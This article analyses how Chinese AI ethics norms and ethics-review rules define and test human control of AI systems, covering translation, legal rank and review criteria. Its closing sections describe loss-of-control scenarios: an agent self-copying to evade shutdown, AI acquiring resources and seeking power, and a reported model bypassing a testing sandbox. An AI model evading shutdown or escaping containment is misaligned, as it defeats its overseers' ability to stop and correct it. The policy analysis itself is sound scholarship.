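# Human control of AI in China's ethics norms and science ethics review rules

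## The documents, their issuers and the ranks of Chinese rules

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated aim of Chinese science policy. In September 2021 a state committee of experts published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 Norms), which say that AI must always remain under human control and that people may stop an AI system at any time. Rules issued by government departments in 2023 and 2026 added a procedure that requires an ethics committee to examine risky research before it begins. For a short list of AI projects, a panel of outside experts then checks the committee's opinion. The list includes highly autonomous automated decision-making systems used in settings that carry risks to safety or personal health.

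The ethics norms developed from Chinese AI policy. The review procedure has an older origin in medicine, which is where most of the vocabulary comes from.

### Ethics review before AI

An ethics committee is a group of people, usually inside a hospital, university or company, who read the plan for a piece of research before it starts and decide whether it may go ahead. SMART (2024), a Chinese medical research body, names as typical cases a trial of a new drug, a novel surgical method and the collection of samples or case data from patients. Under the Chinese rules of 2023 a committee needs at least seven members. Specialists in the field sit beside people with a background in ethics and law, and some members must come from other institutions, according to the English text in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging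 Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents.)

An ethics committee reviews a research plan, including the aim, the methods, the data, the likely risks, and what the researchers intend to do if something goes wrong. The committee belongs to the institution that wants the research done. In product licensing, by contrast, officials examine a finished product, such as a medicine, and decide whether a firm may sell it.

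China also controls AI products, through a process separate from ethics review. A company whose recommendation algorithm can shape public opinion must file the algorithm with the authorities and carry out a safety assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI regulation. The filing concerns a service that the public will use, while ethics review concerns a project. The two processes are still connected. *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a guide from another law firm, Zhong Lun, reports that a working ethics committee has become a vital criterion when AI companies try to register their algorithms.

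This difference matters for human control because a person stops a machine while it is running, often long after the research has ended and somewhere the researchers have never seen. A committee cannot be there, but it can ask whether the design will let somebody intervene and whether the researchers have thought about who that will be.

Gu, You and colleagues (2023) write in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a law firm's commentary on the 2023 rules, that ethics review in China long concentrated on life science and medicine and widened as AI and gene editing advanced. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui claimed to have created the world's first genome-edited babies, which caused an international outcry. On 24 July 2019 a top-level Party commission approved a plan for a national committee on ethics in science and technology (China Daily, *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)*, 2019). A news report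 republished by the Center for Genetics and Society noted that the approval came less than a year after He's claim.

The timing suggests that the scandal over the gene-edited babies hastened the creation of the national committee, but it was probably not the only cause. Zhai Xiaomei, deputy director of the health authorities' expert committee on medical ethics, said in China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019) that people had long been calling for a top-level committee to unify the supervision of research. The scandal is the best-documented origin of the national committee, but only an indirect origin of the later AI rules.

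The medical model also needed adjusting to fit AI. Medical review protects human subjects, but a team training a control system for a chemical plant may have none. The 2023 rules therefore add a category to the usual ones of human participants and laboratory animals. It covers work that involves neither but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Apart from work with people or their data, most AI research that needs review would fall into this category.

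Medicine has its own ethics review rules. The National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法*, which three other bodies co-signed in February 2023, covers research on people and research that uses their samples or data, including health records. Gu and colleagues expect both the medical and the general rules to apply to such work, with the health authorities' rules likely to take priority. An AI project that trains on patients' records could therefore fall under both.

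### The documents, 2019 to 2026

The AI documents in the series begin with eight Governance Principles, which the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee (some translators write "Expert Committee") published on 17 June 2019. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) gives them in English. They include harmony, fairness, privacy and "agile governance". Under the fifth, "Secure/safe and controllable", AI systems should continuously improve their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability. This treats controllability as a quality of the system that developers may achieve gradually, and none of the principles gives anyone a right to switch a system off.

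The 2021 Norms introduced that right. The same committee published them on 25 September 2021 to work out the principles in detail. The text, in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), has six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, and it covers everybody who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, a scope far wider than research.

In December 2021 the national legislature revised the Law on Science and Technology Progress, the basic statute on research. According to Gu and colleagues' summary of Article 112, the employer or the competent authority orders researchers who violate science ethics to correct their conduct. Only the authority can end or revoke the research, and it does so where the work has received public research money or brought unlawful gains. Both later sets of review measures cite this law as their first legal basis.

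The design of the review system dates from March 2022, when the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council (the central government) issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. Nearly every part of the later machinery is already there in outline, as one can see in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025):

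- Institutions that work in areas such as life science, medicine and AI must set up ethics committees where their research touches ethically sensitive areas.
- Experts from outside must check the results of review for high-risk work.
- A national list will identify that high-risk work.
- The authorities should explore specialised and regional review centres.

The Opinions also contain a frank diagnosis. China's arrangements for science ethics were incomplete and had developed unevenly from field to field.

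Ten bodies turned the outline into a procedure by issuing the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) (the 2023 Measures), which cover all sciences. The signatories listed in MOST's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), dated 7 September 2023, include the ministries of science, education, industry and agriculture, three national academies and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. The text became public on 8 October and took effect on 1 December. An attached list gives seven kinds of research that need the outside expert check. Four are biological or medical, and three concern AI or systems that merge people with machines. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (*Chinese Medical Ethics*), count the list and the expert check among the real innovations of the 2023 Measures.

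A draft covering only AI followed in August 2025. CSET translates its title as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* dates the consultation to 7 August.

The final version added the word "review" to the title. Ten departments issued the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), the 2026 AI Measures, on 20 March 2026, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced them publicly on 3 April. The Chinese text, which the Institute of Physics, CAS's *清风物语* (2026) reprints in full, put the measures into effect on the day of issue, two weeks before the public announcement.

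The 2026 AI Measures do not replace the 2023 Measures. An official explanation from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes the older text as the general rule for every field and the newer one as its adaptation to AI, with changes to the scope, the application papers, the points that reviewers look at and the use of a simplified procedure. The general text applies to anything the AI text does not cover. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), likewise called the measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework. That seems right, and it means that nobody can work out from the 2026 text alone what an AI developer must do.

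### Who issues what

The specialist committee that issued the 2019 principles and the 2021 Norms is a body of experts that can advise but cannot make law. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) posted the 2021 Norms on its official website the day after they were published (MOST, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, 2021).

The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, whose creation the Party approved in 2019, is a different body with a confusingly similar role. It covers all sciences, and the 2022 Opinions gave it the task of guiding and coordinating the whole system. Its members are institutions, each of which drafts norms and supervises research in its own area, and MOST runs its secretariat. The committee also has subcommittees for particular fields, and MOST recently released guidelines written by two of them. The medical ethics subcommittee wrote those on research into AI medical imaging,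 released on 27 August 2026 (Liu 2026, *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*). The AI ethics subcommittee wrote those on the development of intelligent robots, released on 30 November (Wen 2026, *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*). AI medical imaging went to the medical subcommittee, so the division between medical ethics and AI ethics still depends on which subcommittee takes up a subject.

The Central Science and Technology Commission, which ranks above the ministries, approved the 2023 Measures before their release. China Policy's *details of new central scitech commission revealed* describes it as the Party leadership's decision-making and coordinating body for science.

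MOST and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) are the two ministries that run the system day to day. Under Article 29 of the 2026 AI Measures, MOST coordinates the supervision of science ethics across the country, and MIIT, with other departments, is responsible for the ethics of AI. MIIT also has the authority to interpret the measures.

Responsibility for the list of high-risk research has shifted since 2022. The 2022 Opinions assigned the national ethics committee to draw it up, and the 2023 Measures assigned MOST to publish it. Since 2026, MIIT and MOST have shared responsibility for the AI list with other departments, with MIIT named first. MIIT is also responsible for the growth of Chinese industry, and the 2026 AI Measures list the healthy development of the AI industry among their purposes and devote a chapter to services and promotion. Geopolitechs' *China Issues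 New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an English translation, interprets this as an approach that both manages risk and promotes development. The text of the measures cannot show whether one ministry can do both equally well.

In late 2026, scientists founded a national society for the ethics of science and technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, Al Bayan's *جمعية لضبط أخلاقيات الابتكار التكنولوجي* reported. The 2022 Opinions had called for such a society, and its president expects it to draw up its own ethical rules and standards.

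### The ranks of Chinese rules

Because so many bodies issue these documents, a document's force depends heavily on its rank. The Law on Legislation sets the formal ranking, and the Law on Administrative Penalties specifies which kinds of document may create penalties.

| Rank | Who makes it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Create duties and penalties of every kind. Only a law can define a crime or allow detention. |
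| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | The State Council | Work out a law in detail and create penalties short of detention. |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | A ministry or similar central body | Apply higher rules to one field. On its own authority it can add warnings, public criticism and limited fines. |
| Normative document (规范性文件) | Any authority with administrative powers | Tell officials and institutions how to carry out higher rules. It cannot create a penalty. |
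| Committee norm | An expert committee | Recommend conduct. It has no place in the formal order and binds nobody by itself. |

Most of China's AI-specific documents are in the middle and lower rows. Xie and colleagues describe departmental rules and normative documents under three general laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

Titles are a poor guide to rank. Ministries use the word "measures" (办法) for both departmental rules and normative documents, and MOST's website files the 2023 Measures among the normative documents. "Opinions" sounds weaker still in English, but the 2022 Opinions came from the offices of the Party leadership and the central government, with an order to all regions and departments to carry them out. An earlier draft, from MOST, was titled "Guiding Opinions". In a note to its translation, CSET treats the shorter title as a step down in authority,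 but the change of issuer suggests the opposite. The Opinions fall outside the table. They create no offence that a court could try, but no ministry is free to ignore them, and both sets of measures cite them right after the law.

Under the Opinions, officials were also to study legislation for life science, medicine and AI in the five years to 2025, and to promptly raise important ethics norms to the rank of laws and regulations. For AI, this had led to another set of trial measures by the spring of 2026.

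The 2021 Norms are in the bottom row, so they have the least formal authority of these documents. They also contain the broadest statement on the subject, that AI must always be under human control. CSET notes in its introduction to the Norms that the document does not specify how they will be enforced or mention a punishment for breaking them.

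## What the 2021 Norms mean by human control

The commitment that AI will always remain under human control rests on a single sentence, Article 3(4) of the 2021 Norms. It is the fourth of the six basic requirements and is headed "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). In MOST's Chinese text, the sentence lists four entitlements and then concludes that AI must always be under human control. People must have full power to decide for themselves, and they may choose whether to accept a service that AI provides, may leave an interaction with AI at any time, and may stop an AI system at any time.

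The Norms do not define control separately, so its meaning has to come from the four entitlements. On this reading, a system is under human control if people can refuse it, leave it, stop it and still make their own decisions. The words "at any time" and "always" allow no exceptions. Nobody has to watch the system or understand what it is doing, provided that somebody can step in.

### The four entitlements

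The power of decision is the broadest of the four and the hardest to apply. A strict reading would rule out any system that decides something about a person without human involvement, such as a program that rejects loan applications. A looser reading, which requires only that people chose to deploy the program and can overrule it, fits the rest of the document better. No article bans automated decisions, and Article 9 encourages people to apply many kinds of AI to practical economic and social problems.

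The right to refuse a service has firmer support. Article 16 requires suppliers to tell users that a product contains AI and label its functions and limits, because people cannot refuse AI they do not know about. Under Article 19, anyone who uses AI must respect the right of "relevant parties" (相关主体) not to use it. It is less certain that a person who refuses will get an alternative, since Article 3(2) calls for alternatives only for vulnerable and special groups who need them.

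Under Article 16, suppliers must also offer users a simple and understandable way to choose or quit the "AI mode". The phrase suggests a product that keeps working without AI, like a customer hotline where the caller can ask for a person. Many AI products have no other mode, so users can only quit the AI by giving up the product.

The right to stop a system has the least support in the later chapters. No article requires developers to build an off switch. Under Article 12, in the research chapter, developers should improve controllability, transparency, explainability and reliability, and "gradually" make systems verifiable, auditable and predictable. A stop function would improve controllability, but a developer could comply by improving it in other ways. Ethics review, which later became the main instrument, appears only in Article 13, as a safeguard against biased data and algorithms.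 Article 15, in the supply chapter, forbids the sale of products that fall short of quality standards, which would help only where a standard already requires a means of stopping the system.

Article 17, on emergencies, comes closest. Suppliers must draw up emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses, monitor their systems, respond to users' feedback and prevent systemic failures. They must also be ready at all times to help relevant parties intervene in an AI system, in line with laws and rules, to reduce losses and avoid risks. This duty to assist continues after the sale, but an intervention can mean correcting or limiting a system as well as stopping it. Article 22 asks users to learn the skills needed for operation, maintenance and emergency response.

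### Suspend or terminate

Translators disagree about what people may do to a running system. The Chinese verb is 中止, which CSET translates as "terminate". AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a third party's translation, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which uses "suspend". Shen's *South China Morning Post* article, *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, uses "discontinue". The choice matters because a right to terminate a system would include keeping it off, whereas if people may only suspend it, somebody else may decide when it starts again.

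Part of the trouble is that Chinese has two verbs pronounced zhōng zhǐ: 中止, which begins with the character for "middle", and 终止, which begins with the character for "end". A usage note in Hanbook's *zhōng zhǐ*, an online dictionary entry for 终止, translates 中止 as "discontinue or suspend" and 终止 as "stop or terminate". The concise dictionary from Taiwan's Ministry of Education defines 中止 as stopping midway. China's trademark office (2023), in *《评审案件中止情形规范》解读*, also uses 中止 for a pause, applying it to cases that examiners put on hold because the status of an earlier trademark is undecided.

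Everyday usage of 中止 is looser. Hanbook's separate entry for the word includes suspending aid and diplomatic relations, which people can resume, but also breaking off talks, winding up a business and abandoning a crime. A translator therefore had some grounds for choosing "discontinue".

The best evidence comes from Chinese diplomatic papers on autonomous weapons, because they contain almost the same formula and have official or semi-official English versions. In December 2021, less than three months after the Norms, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called for weapon systems to be under human control, with efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". A working paper of July 2022 (China, 2022) used both "terminate" and "suspend". It described an unacceptable weapon as, among other things, one that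 nobody can terminate once it has started, and an acceptable weapon as one that is always under human control and that people can suspend at any time. The Chinese edition of a glossary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, preserves this wording, using 终止 for the unacceptable weapon and 中止 for the acceptable one.

Chinese drafters in a related field thus distinguished the two verbs within one document and used 中止 for the milder act. "Suspend" is the best translation of 中止 in Article 3(4), and "terminate" is too strong. But Chinese institutions do not translate the phrase uniformly. The English edition of the glossary, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has "allow human intervention at any time", which is even weaker than "suspend".

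In practice, the difference between suspending a system and shutting it down permanently can be small. Someone who may suspend a system at any time can keep it off indefinitely by suspending it again whenever it restarts. The difference is large when one person suspends the system and another restarts it, or when people disagree over whether to retire it permanently. The Norms do not expressly give anyone the right to have a system withdrawn or deleted.

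### Control and responsibility

AGORA's translation also adds a word to Article 3(4), ending it with "meaningful human control" where the Chinese has only "human control" (人类控制). The longer phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, explains it as a requirement that humans keep sufficient oversight, judgement and accountability over critical functions, above all the choice of targets. The word "meaningful" therefore sets a standard for the quality of control. The Chinese sentence does not exclude control that few people would call meaningful, such as that of an operator with half a second to press a stop button.

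Article 3(5) partly makes up for this. Under it, humans are the ultimate responsible party (最终责任主体), and those involved in AI must clarify who is responsible for what, set up ways of holding people to account, and not evade investigation. The main effect is that a company cannot answer a complaint by saying that the algorithm decided.

The paragraph does not identify the human who is responsible. In *AI Ethics*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kaushik (2021) complained that the phrase needed explaining. The Norms also do not require that the person responsible for a system be able to stop it. A hospital could be held responsible for a device that only its manufacturer knows how to switch off. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, China insists in a single sentence on both human responsibility and human control of the weapon systems concerned.

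### Who holds each right

Article 3(4) gives all four entitlements to 人类, which means humans or humankind. The Norms use the narrower terms "individual" (个人) in the paragraph on privacy, "user" (用户) in Article 16 and "relevant parties" in Articles 17 and 19. The broader term 人类 leaves open whether the right to stop a system belongs to each person or to people in general.

The answer probably differs by entitlement. Only an individual can refuse a taxi ride or leave a chat, so the rights to refuse and to leave make sense only for individuals. But stopping a system affects everyone who relies on it, and a shared service that any user could halt would not survive for long. The more workable reading is that someone, usually the operator, must always be able to stop the system.

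The duties are just as broad and fall even on a consumer who buys a smart speaker. Only the later chapters divide the work.

| Entitlement | Who can exercise it in practice | Who owes a matching duty |
|---|---|---|
| Full power of decision | Whoever deploys the system or can overrule it | No specific party |
| Accepting or refusing a service | The user, and other relevant parties under Article 19 | Suppliers, who must disclose the AI, and those who use AI, who must respect a refusal |
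| Leaving an interaction | The user | Suppliers, who must provide a simple way out |
| Stopping the system | Whoever has the controls, usually the operator | Developers, who must improve controllability, and suppliers, who must help with lawful intervention |

This division gives bystanders little protection. A pedestrian has not accepted a service from a passing robot and has no interaction to leave, so the rights to refuse a service and to withdraw from an interaction don't help her. Article 15 gives her some protection by requiring suppliers to avoid design defects that injure people. Under Article 3(4) she may also stop the system, but no article gives her a means of doing so.

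### A taxi, a patient and a courier

A passenger in a driverless taxi has the clearest position under the Norms. He can decline the ride, and the company must tell him beforehand that AI will drive. But he cannot leave a moving car, so his right to leave at any time depends on some power to stop it. An instant halt in the fast lane could kill him and others. The Norms contain no exception for the time a car needs to pull over, but Article 17's aims of reducing losses and avoiding risks support a controlled stop over an immediate one. The term "suspend" fits this well, because the car can wait at the kerb until the passenger gets out or continues the ride. His right hardly extends to the software that drives the rest of the fleet, which only the company can stop, either by choice or on an authority's order.

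A harder case is a patient kept alive by a drug whose dose is set by software, if stopping the pump would harm her. The phrase "at any time" contains no exception for harm, yet Article 3(1) puts human well-being first in the list of basic norms, and Article 15 requires suppliers to prevent injury. Separating the AI system from the machine it runs resolves the conflict, because Article 3(4) allows people to stop the operation of the AI system. The pump can continue at a fixed rate while a nurse takes over the dosing, much as a user under Article 16 quits the AI mode and keeps the product. This works only if the designers provided a manual mode and the staff know how to use it, so Article 22 has a practical purpose here. The Norms have no rule on who decides for an unconscious patient, or on what happens when no human could do the job fast enough.

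The entitlements barely cover the courier. An algorithm assigns his orders, sets his delivery times and rates his work. He did not choose it, and it is doubtful that he is receiving a service at all. Article 2 defines use as buying, consuming and operating AI products. The delivery company clearly uses the algorithm, while the courier operates an app connected to it. Article 19 is his best argument because it protects all relevant parties, whether or not they are users. But it provides no other way to get orders, so refusing the algorithm means refusing the job. Article 7 forbids the misuse of power, but it is directed more at officials and regulators than at employers, because the Norms define "management activities" as policymaking, standard-setting, resource allocation and supervision.

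A courier can hardly have the right to stop the dispatch system alone, because stopping it would also stop every other courier's pay. The company's managers can stop it at any time, which is enough to put it under human control in the sense of Article 3(4). That control may mean little to the courier, since the managers control him through the system.

### Exit, shutdown and the power of the state

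A user who exits an AI system stops only their own use of it, while an operator can shut it down for everyone. The state can also order a shutdown against the wishes of both the operator and the users, even when the system works exactly as its makers intended. In that case the state is controlling a company, and the machine may never have been out of control.

Article 3(4) does not expressly give the state power to close a service. Article 17 is the provision most likely to allow for this. Its reference to laws and rules suggests intervention by someone with legal authority, such as a regulator or the police, and the supplier must be ready to help. That authority would have to come from another law.

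The state also has duties under the Norms. Article 2 covers drafting policy and supervising AI, and the chapter on management is largely about such work, although AGORA's entry classes the document as applying primarily to the private sector. Article 7 forbids the improper use of power against people's lawful rights. Article 3(4) contains no exemption for public bodies, so read literally, it would allow a resident to refuse a city's AI services. Officials could easily respond by citing Article 3(1), which gives priority to the public interest.

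Chinese policy uses the word "controllable" (可控) in several ways, which adds to the confusion. Article 12 lists it alongside reliability as a quality of a system. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China put forward in 2023, uses it in much the same way and deals with state authority separately, by requiring firms that supply AI abroad to obey the host country's laws. The foreign ministry's 2021 position paper has "manageability" in a nearly identical list, a translation that could imply a manager other than the user. Article 8 of the Norms, on risk prevention, uses a related word, 管控, for managing and controlling ethical risks, and assigns that task to those who govern AI.

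Control can also mean independence from foreign suppliers. The phrase 自主可控, roughly "self-reliant and controllable", describes technology that China can make and maintain without depending on other countries. It appears in the title of the research series that includes *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen, 2021), a study of how China should supervise AI ethics. The first half of the phrase, 自主, is also the word Article 3(4) uses for people's power to decide for themselves. A chip made entirely in China could be controllable in this sense and still run a system that no user can switch off. Article 3(4) is about people and running systems, and does not mention where the technology comes from.

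### How readers took the Norms in 2021

Press coverage disagreed about whom the Norms were meant to empower. Verdict, a business news site, stressed user autonomy and privacy. Shen's article connected the emphasis on users' rights with Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies. The text supports both readings, since Article 16 is a consumer protection clause and Article 14 forbids data and platform monopolies.

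Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at Merics, a German think tank on China, gave Shen a broader interpretation. She thought China was opting for a "heavy-handed model", in which the state tries to manage the long-term social changes that AI will bring, "from social alienation to existential risks". She also called the thinking behind it remarkably forward-looking.

Her description fits the aims of the Norms better than their wording. They cover the whole life of an AI system, and Article 8 asks those who govern AI to prepare for the worst and build early warning systems. But Article 10 relies on researchers to restrain and examine themselves, and the OECD's database entry, *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, lists the document as non-binding. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, described a milder purpose. He said that small problems everyone ignores can grow until the public turns against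 a technology, so the Norms give companies a clear standard and government departments a guideline. Arcesati's view was more accurate as a forecast, since compulsory ethics review followed two years later.

Kaushik expected the requirements on control to be extremely burdensome for companies, and he found the whole document loosely drafted. The burden would be very heavy if any user could halt a whole service, but modest if users could only stop using it themselves and operators could shut it down, which many companies can already offer. Some of the looseness came from his translation. He quotes a standard as telling managers to "rush for quick success", where the Chinese tells them not to. He is still right that Article 3(4) needs explaining, which Article 23 leaves to the committee that issued the Norms.

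Some people who worry about AI catastrophes interpreted the Norms as a policy on loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop a powerful system, although the text never uses the term. The wording gives this interpretation a fair amount of support. Humans must always keep control and have the right to stop a system at any time, and both requirements cover research as well as finished products. A system that prevented its operators from switching it off would clearly breach Article 3(4), whatever the drafters intended.

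Human control in the 2021 Norms seems to have been meant for everyday problems with AI. Article 1 lists bias, discrimination and leaks of private information as problems to avoid, and MOST's introduction lists similar public concerns. The right to stop a system comes directly after the rights to refuse a service and to leave an interaction, which are matters of consumer choice. No article deals with a system that resists correction or acquires abilities its makers did not expect.

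Chinese officials have written directly about the danger of AI escaping human control in other documents. Under the 2022 working paper on weapons, one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon is that it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. In March 2026, a defence ministry spokesman called for people to stay in charge of military AI and prevent loss of control (失控), according to *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026). The 2021 Norms are broad enough to cover a system that escapes human control, but they contain no instructions for its developers on how to prevent this.

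## Controllability as a test in ethics review

A developer could agree with the 2021 Norms without changing anything, but the review measures that followed require a committee to examine controllability before research begins. If members doubt that people can control a proposed system, they may send the project back or reject it.

### From one word to three questions

Article 15(5) of the 2023 Measures covers research that involves data and algorithms. It requires the design, implementation and application of algorithms, models and systems to comply with the principles of "fairness, justice, transparency, reliability, and controllability", in CSET's translation. The Measures do not explain "controllability". The same paragraph calls for reasonable emergency plans and for measures to protect users' rights, but it does not specify who must be able to control the system, or how.

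The draft of August 2025 supplied an explanation, and the 2026 AI Measures kept most of it, rephrased as questions for the committee.

| Text | The system | Its users | Monitoring and emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Measures, Article 15(5) | Complies with the principles of reliability and controllability | Have comprehensive and appropriate protection of their rights and interests | Emergency plans are reasonable |
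| August 2025 draft, Article 15(2) | Can withstand open environments, extreme conditions and disruptive factors | Can control, guide and intervene in basic operations | Monitoring is continuous, and timely remedies are possible in an emergency |
| 2026 AI Measures, Article 15(3) | Is robust enough for open environments, extreme situations and interference | Can control, guide and intervene in basic operation | The team has a plan for continuous monitoring and another for emergencies |

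Robustness means that a system keeps working properly when conditions differ from those its developers planned for. An open environment is one the developers cannot arrange in advance, such as a street instead of a test track. A committee reviewing a delivery robot would want to know whether it copes with heavy rain and crowds, whether somebody can redirect it, and what the team will do if it knocks a person over.

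The last column of the table shows that the final text is slightly weaker than the draft on emergencies. The draft, as CSET translates it, required the team to be able to take timely remedial measures, whereas the final text requires a plan. A committee can check a plan more easily before a project starts, but a team can write a good plan for a system that it could not stop in time. Article 15(2) of the 2023 Measures, which remain the general rule, partly makes up for this by requiring an emergency plan to be scientific, appropriate and workable.

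Article 3 of the 2026 AI Measures adopts the heading of Article 3(4) of the Norms, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness", as an ethical principle. The 2023 Measures had no such principle. The 2026 Measures take only the heading from Article 3(4), and their review criteria do not include the right to stop a system. The strongest verb in the criteria is "intervene" (干预).

The clause on user intervention is ambiguous. Geopolitechs translates it as a question about whether users can intervene in "the basic operation of models and systems". The Chinese grammar also allows the "basic operations" to be the users' own actions, which would mean that users must have the basic controls they need to steer the system. On Geopolitechs' reading, a developer could prevent users from intervening in advanced functions. On the other reading, the controls could be simple but would have to work on the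 whole system.

The committee also has to decide who the user is. The Chinese word, 使用者, means anyone who uses the system, such as an engineer running a chemical plant or a customer using a chatbot. A system that its operator can control but its customers cannot might therefore pass. Couriers who take orders from an algorithm are more likely to be protected by the fairness criterion, under which reviewers ask what the developers have done to prevent "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨). Geopolitechs reports that algorithm audits in ride-hailing and food delivery now require a human override for this reason, although the AI Measures contain no such rule.

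### The application file

Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures lists what the head of a project must submit. Most of the material that bears on control is in the project plan and the risk assessment:

- the way the algorithms will work, the methods of testing and evaluation, and the expected fields of use and groups of users
- an assessment of the ethical risks that the expected application could bring
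- measures for monitoring those risks and giving early warning
- plans for preventing and containing the risks and for handling emergencies
- a written commitment to follow AI ethics and research integrity

The list has no separate entry for the means of stopping or overriding the system. The applicant describes how the team will test it, but need not supply results. A committee can ask for more, because Article 12 lists only what the file "mainly" includes, and Article 9 of the 2023 Measures lets committees request any other material they think necessary. Depending on how demanding it is, a committee could ask for a trial in which an operator takes over or approve the project on a description.

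Under the 2025 draft, the risk assessment would have covered misuse and abuse of the technology as well as its intended use. The final version mentions only the risks of its expected application, though it adds the monitoring measures. The omission matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) warned that others can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. Even if a developer builds in every control that Article 15(3) mentions, someone else may later remove them all, and a risk assessment limited to expected use need not discuss this.

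### What reviewers do not have to ask

None of the three texts sets a threshold, such as a maximum time for a person to take over, a minimum share of interventions that must succeed, or a degree of autonomy at which a project fails. None requires anyone to demonstrate a shutdown. The robustness question concerns disturbances from the system's surroundings, so a committee can answer it fully without considering whether the system might resist its operators.

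The initial ethics review includes no shutdown test, partly because committees review most projects before the system exists. Follow-up reviews take place once there is something to test, but Article 19 of the 2023 Measures does not include a shutdown test in them either. Reviewers check how the project is going, whether the team has carried out its safeguards and whether the risks have changed. For the riskiest projects, an expert panel judges whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, but Article 29 gives the panel no separate measure of controllability.

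The criterion also leaves out the person at the controls. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a report on ethics and superintelligence, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University give the example of a driver who must be ready to take over from an automated car at any time. The more reliable the system is, the less alert the driver becomes and the worse he handles an emergency. Reviewers who ask only whether users *can* intervene would pass this car, since its brake and steering wheel work. They could ask how the team keeps drivers attentive, perhaps as part of the emergency plan, but the criterion does not require it.

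### Intervention and loss of control

Article 15(3) deals with controls that people can use. Many AI researchers worry about loss of control in which such controls exist but the system defeats them. For example, if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) has already copied itself to another machine, it remains active even after an operator successfully cuts the power to the original server.

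Chinese writers have only recently tried to define the term. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by the military lawyer Li Qiang, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature and proposed one. Under this definition, control is lost if a system does not operate according to the goals that humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This is broad enough to include a faulty thermostat, which meets the first condition, and a machine with a broken stop button, which meets the second. The definition does not require the machine to resist control.

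Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state organises or plans the group's military actions as well as paying for or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The distinction is useful for AI because a company may direct what its agent does in general without having any say in a specific purchase or message. Article 15(3) does not specify which kind of control a committee should look for.

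The main official description of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 published the first version on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guided the work. The framework describes a scenario instead of defining the term. It does not rule out that a future AI could obtain outside resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

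Version 2.0 (September 2025) added a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence to the start of this sequence. It also added a principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, which requires that AI always remain under human control. This passage explicitly uses the language of the 2021 Norms as a defence against threats to human survival.

Version 2.0 recommends several measures that come closer to a test than anything in the ethics review rules. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, single out a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker here halts a system when it crosses a set limit. Version 2.0 also recommends that developers regularly test their models for signs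 of a potential loss of control. The English edition of the Tsinghua glossary says that developers "will be required" to do so, but the Chinese text has no such verb, and Sheehan and Singer note that the framework is not binding.

The framework has two weaknesses as a guide for reviewers. First, it also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to extremists, a different danger in which the problem is a human user. Second, its emphasis on self-awareness could make the subject seem remote, though a system does not need to be self-aware to get around a restriction. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. A committee could test for that behaviour without taking a position on machine consciousness.

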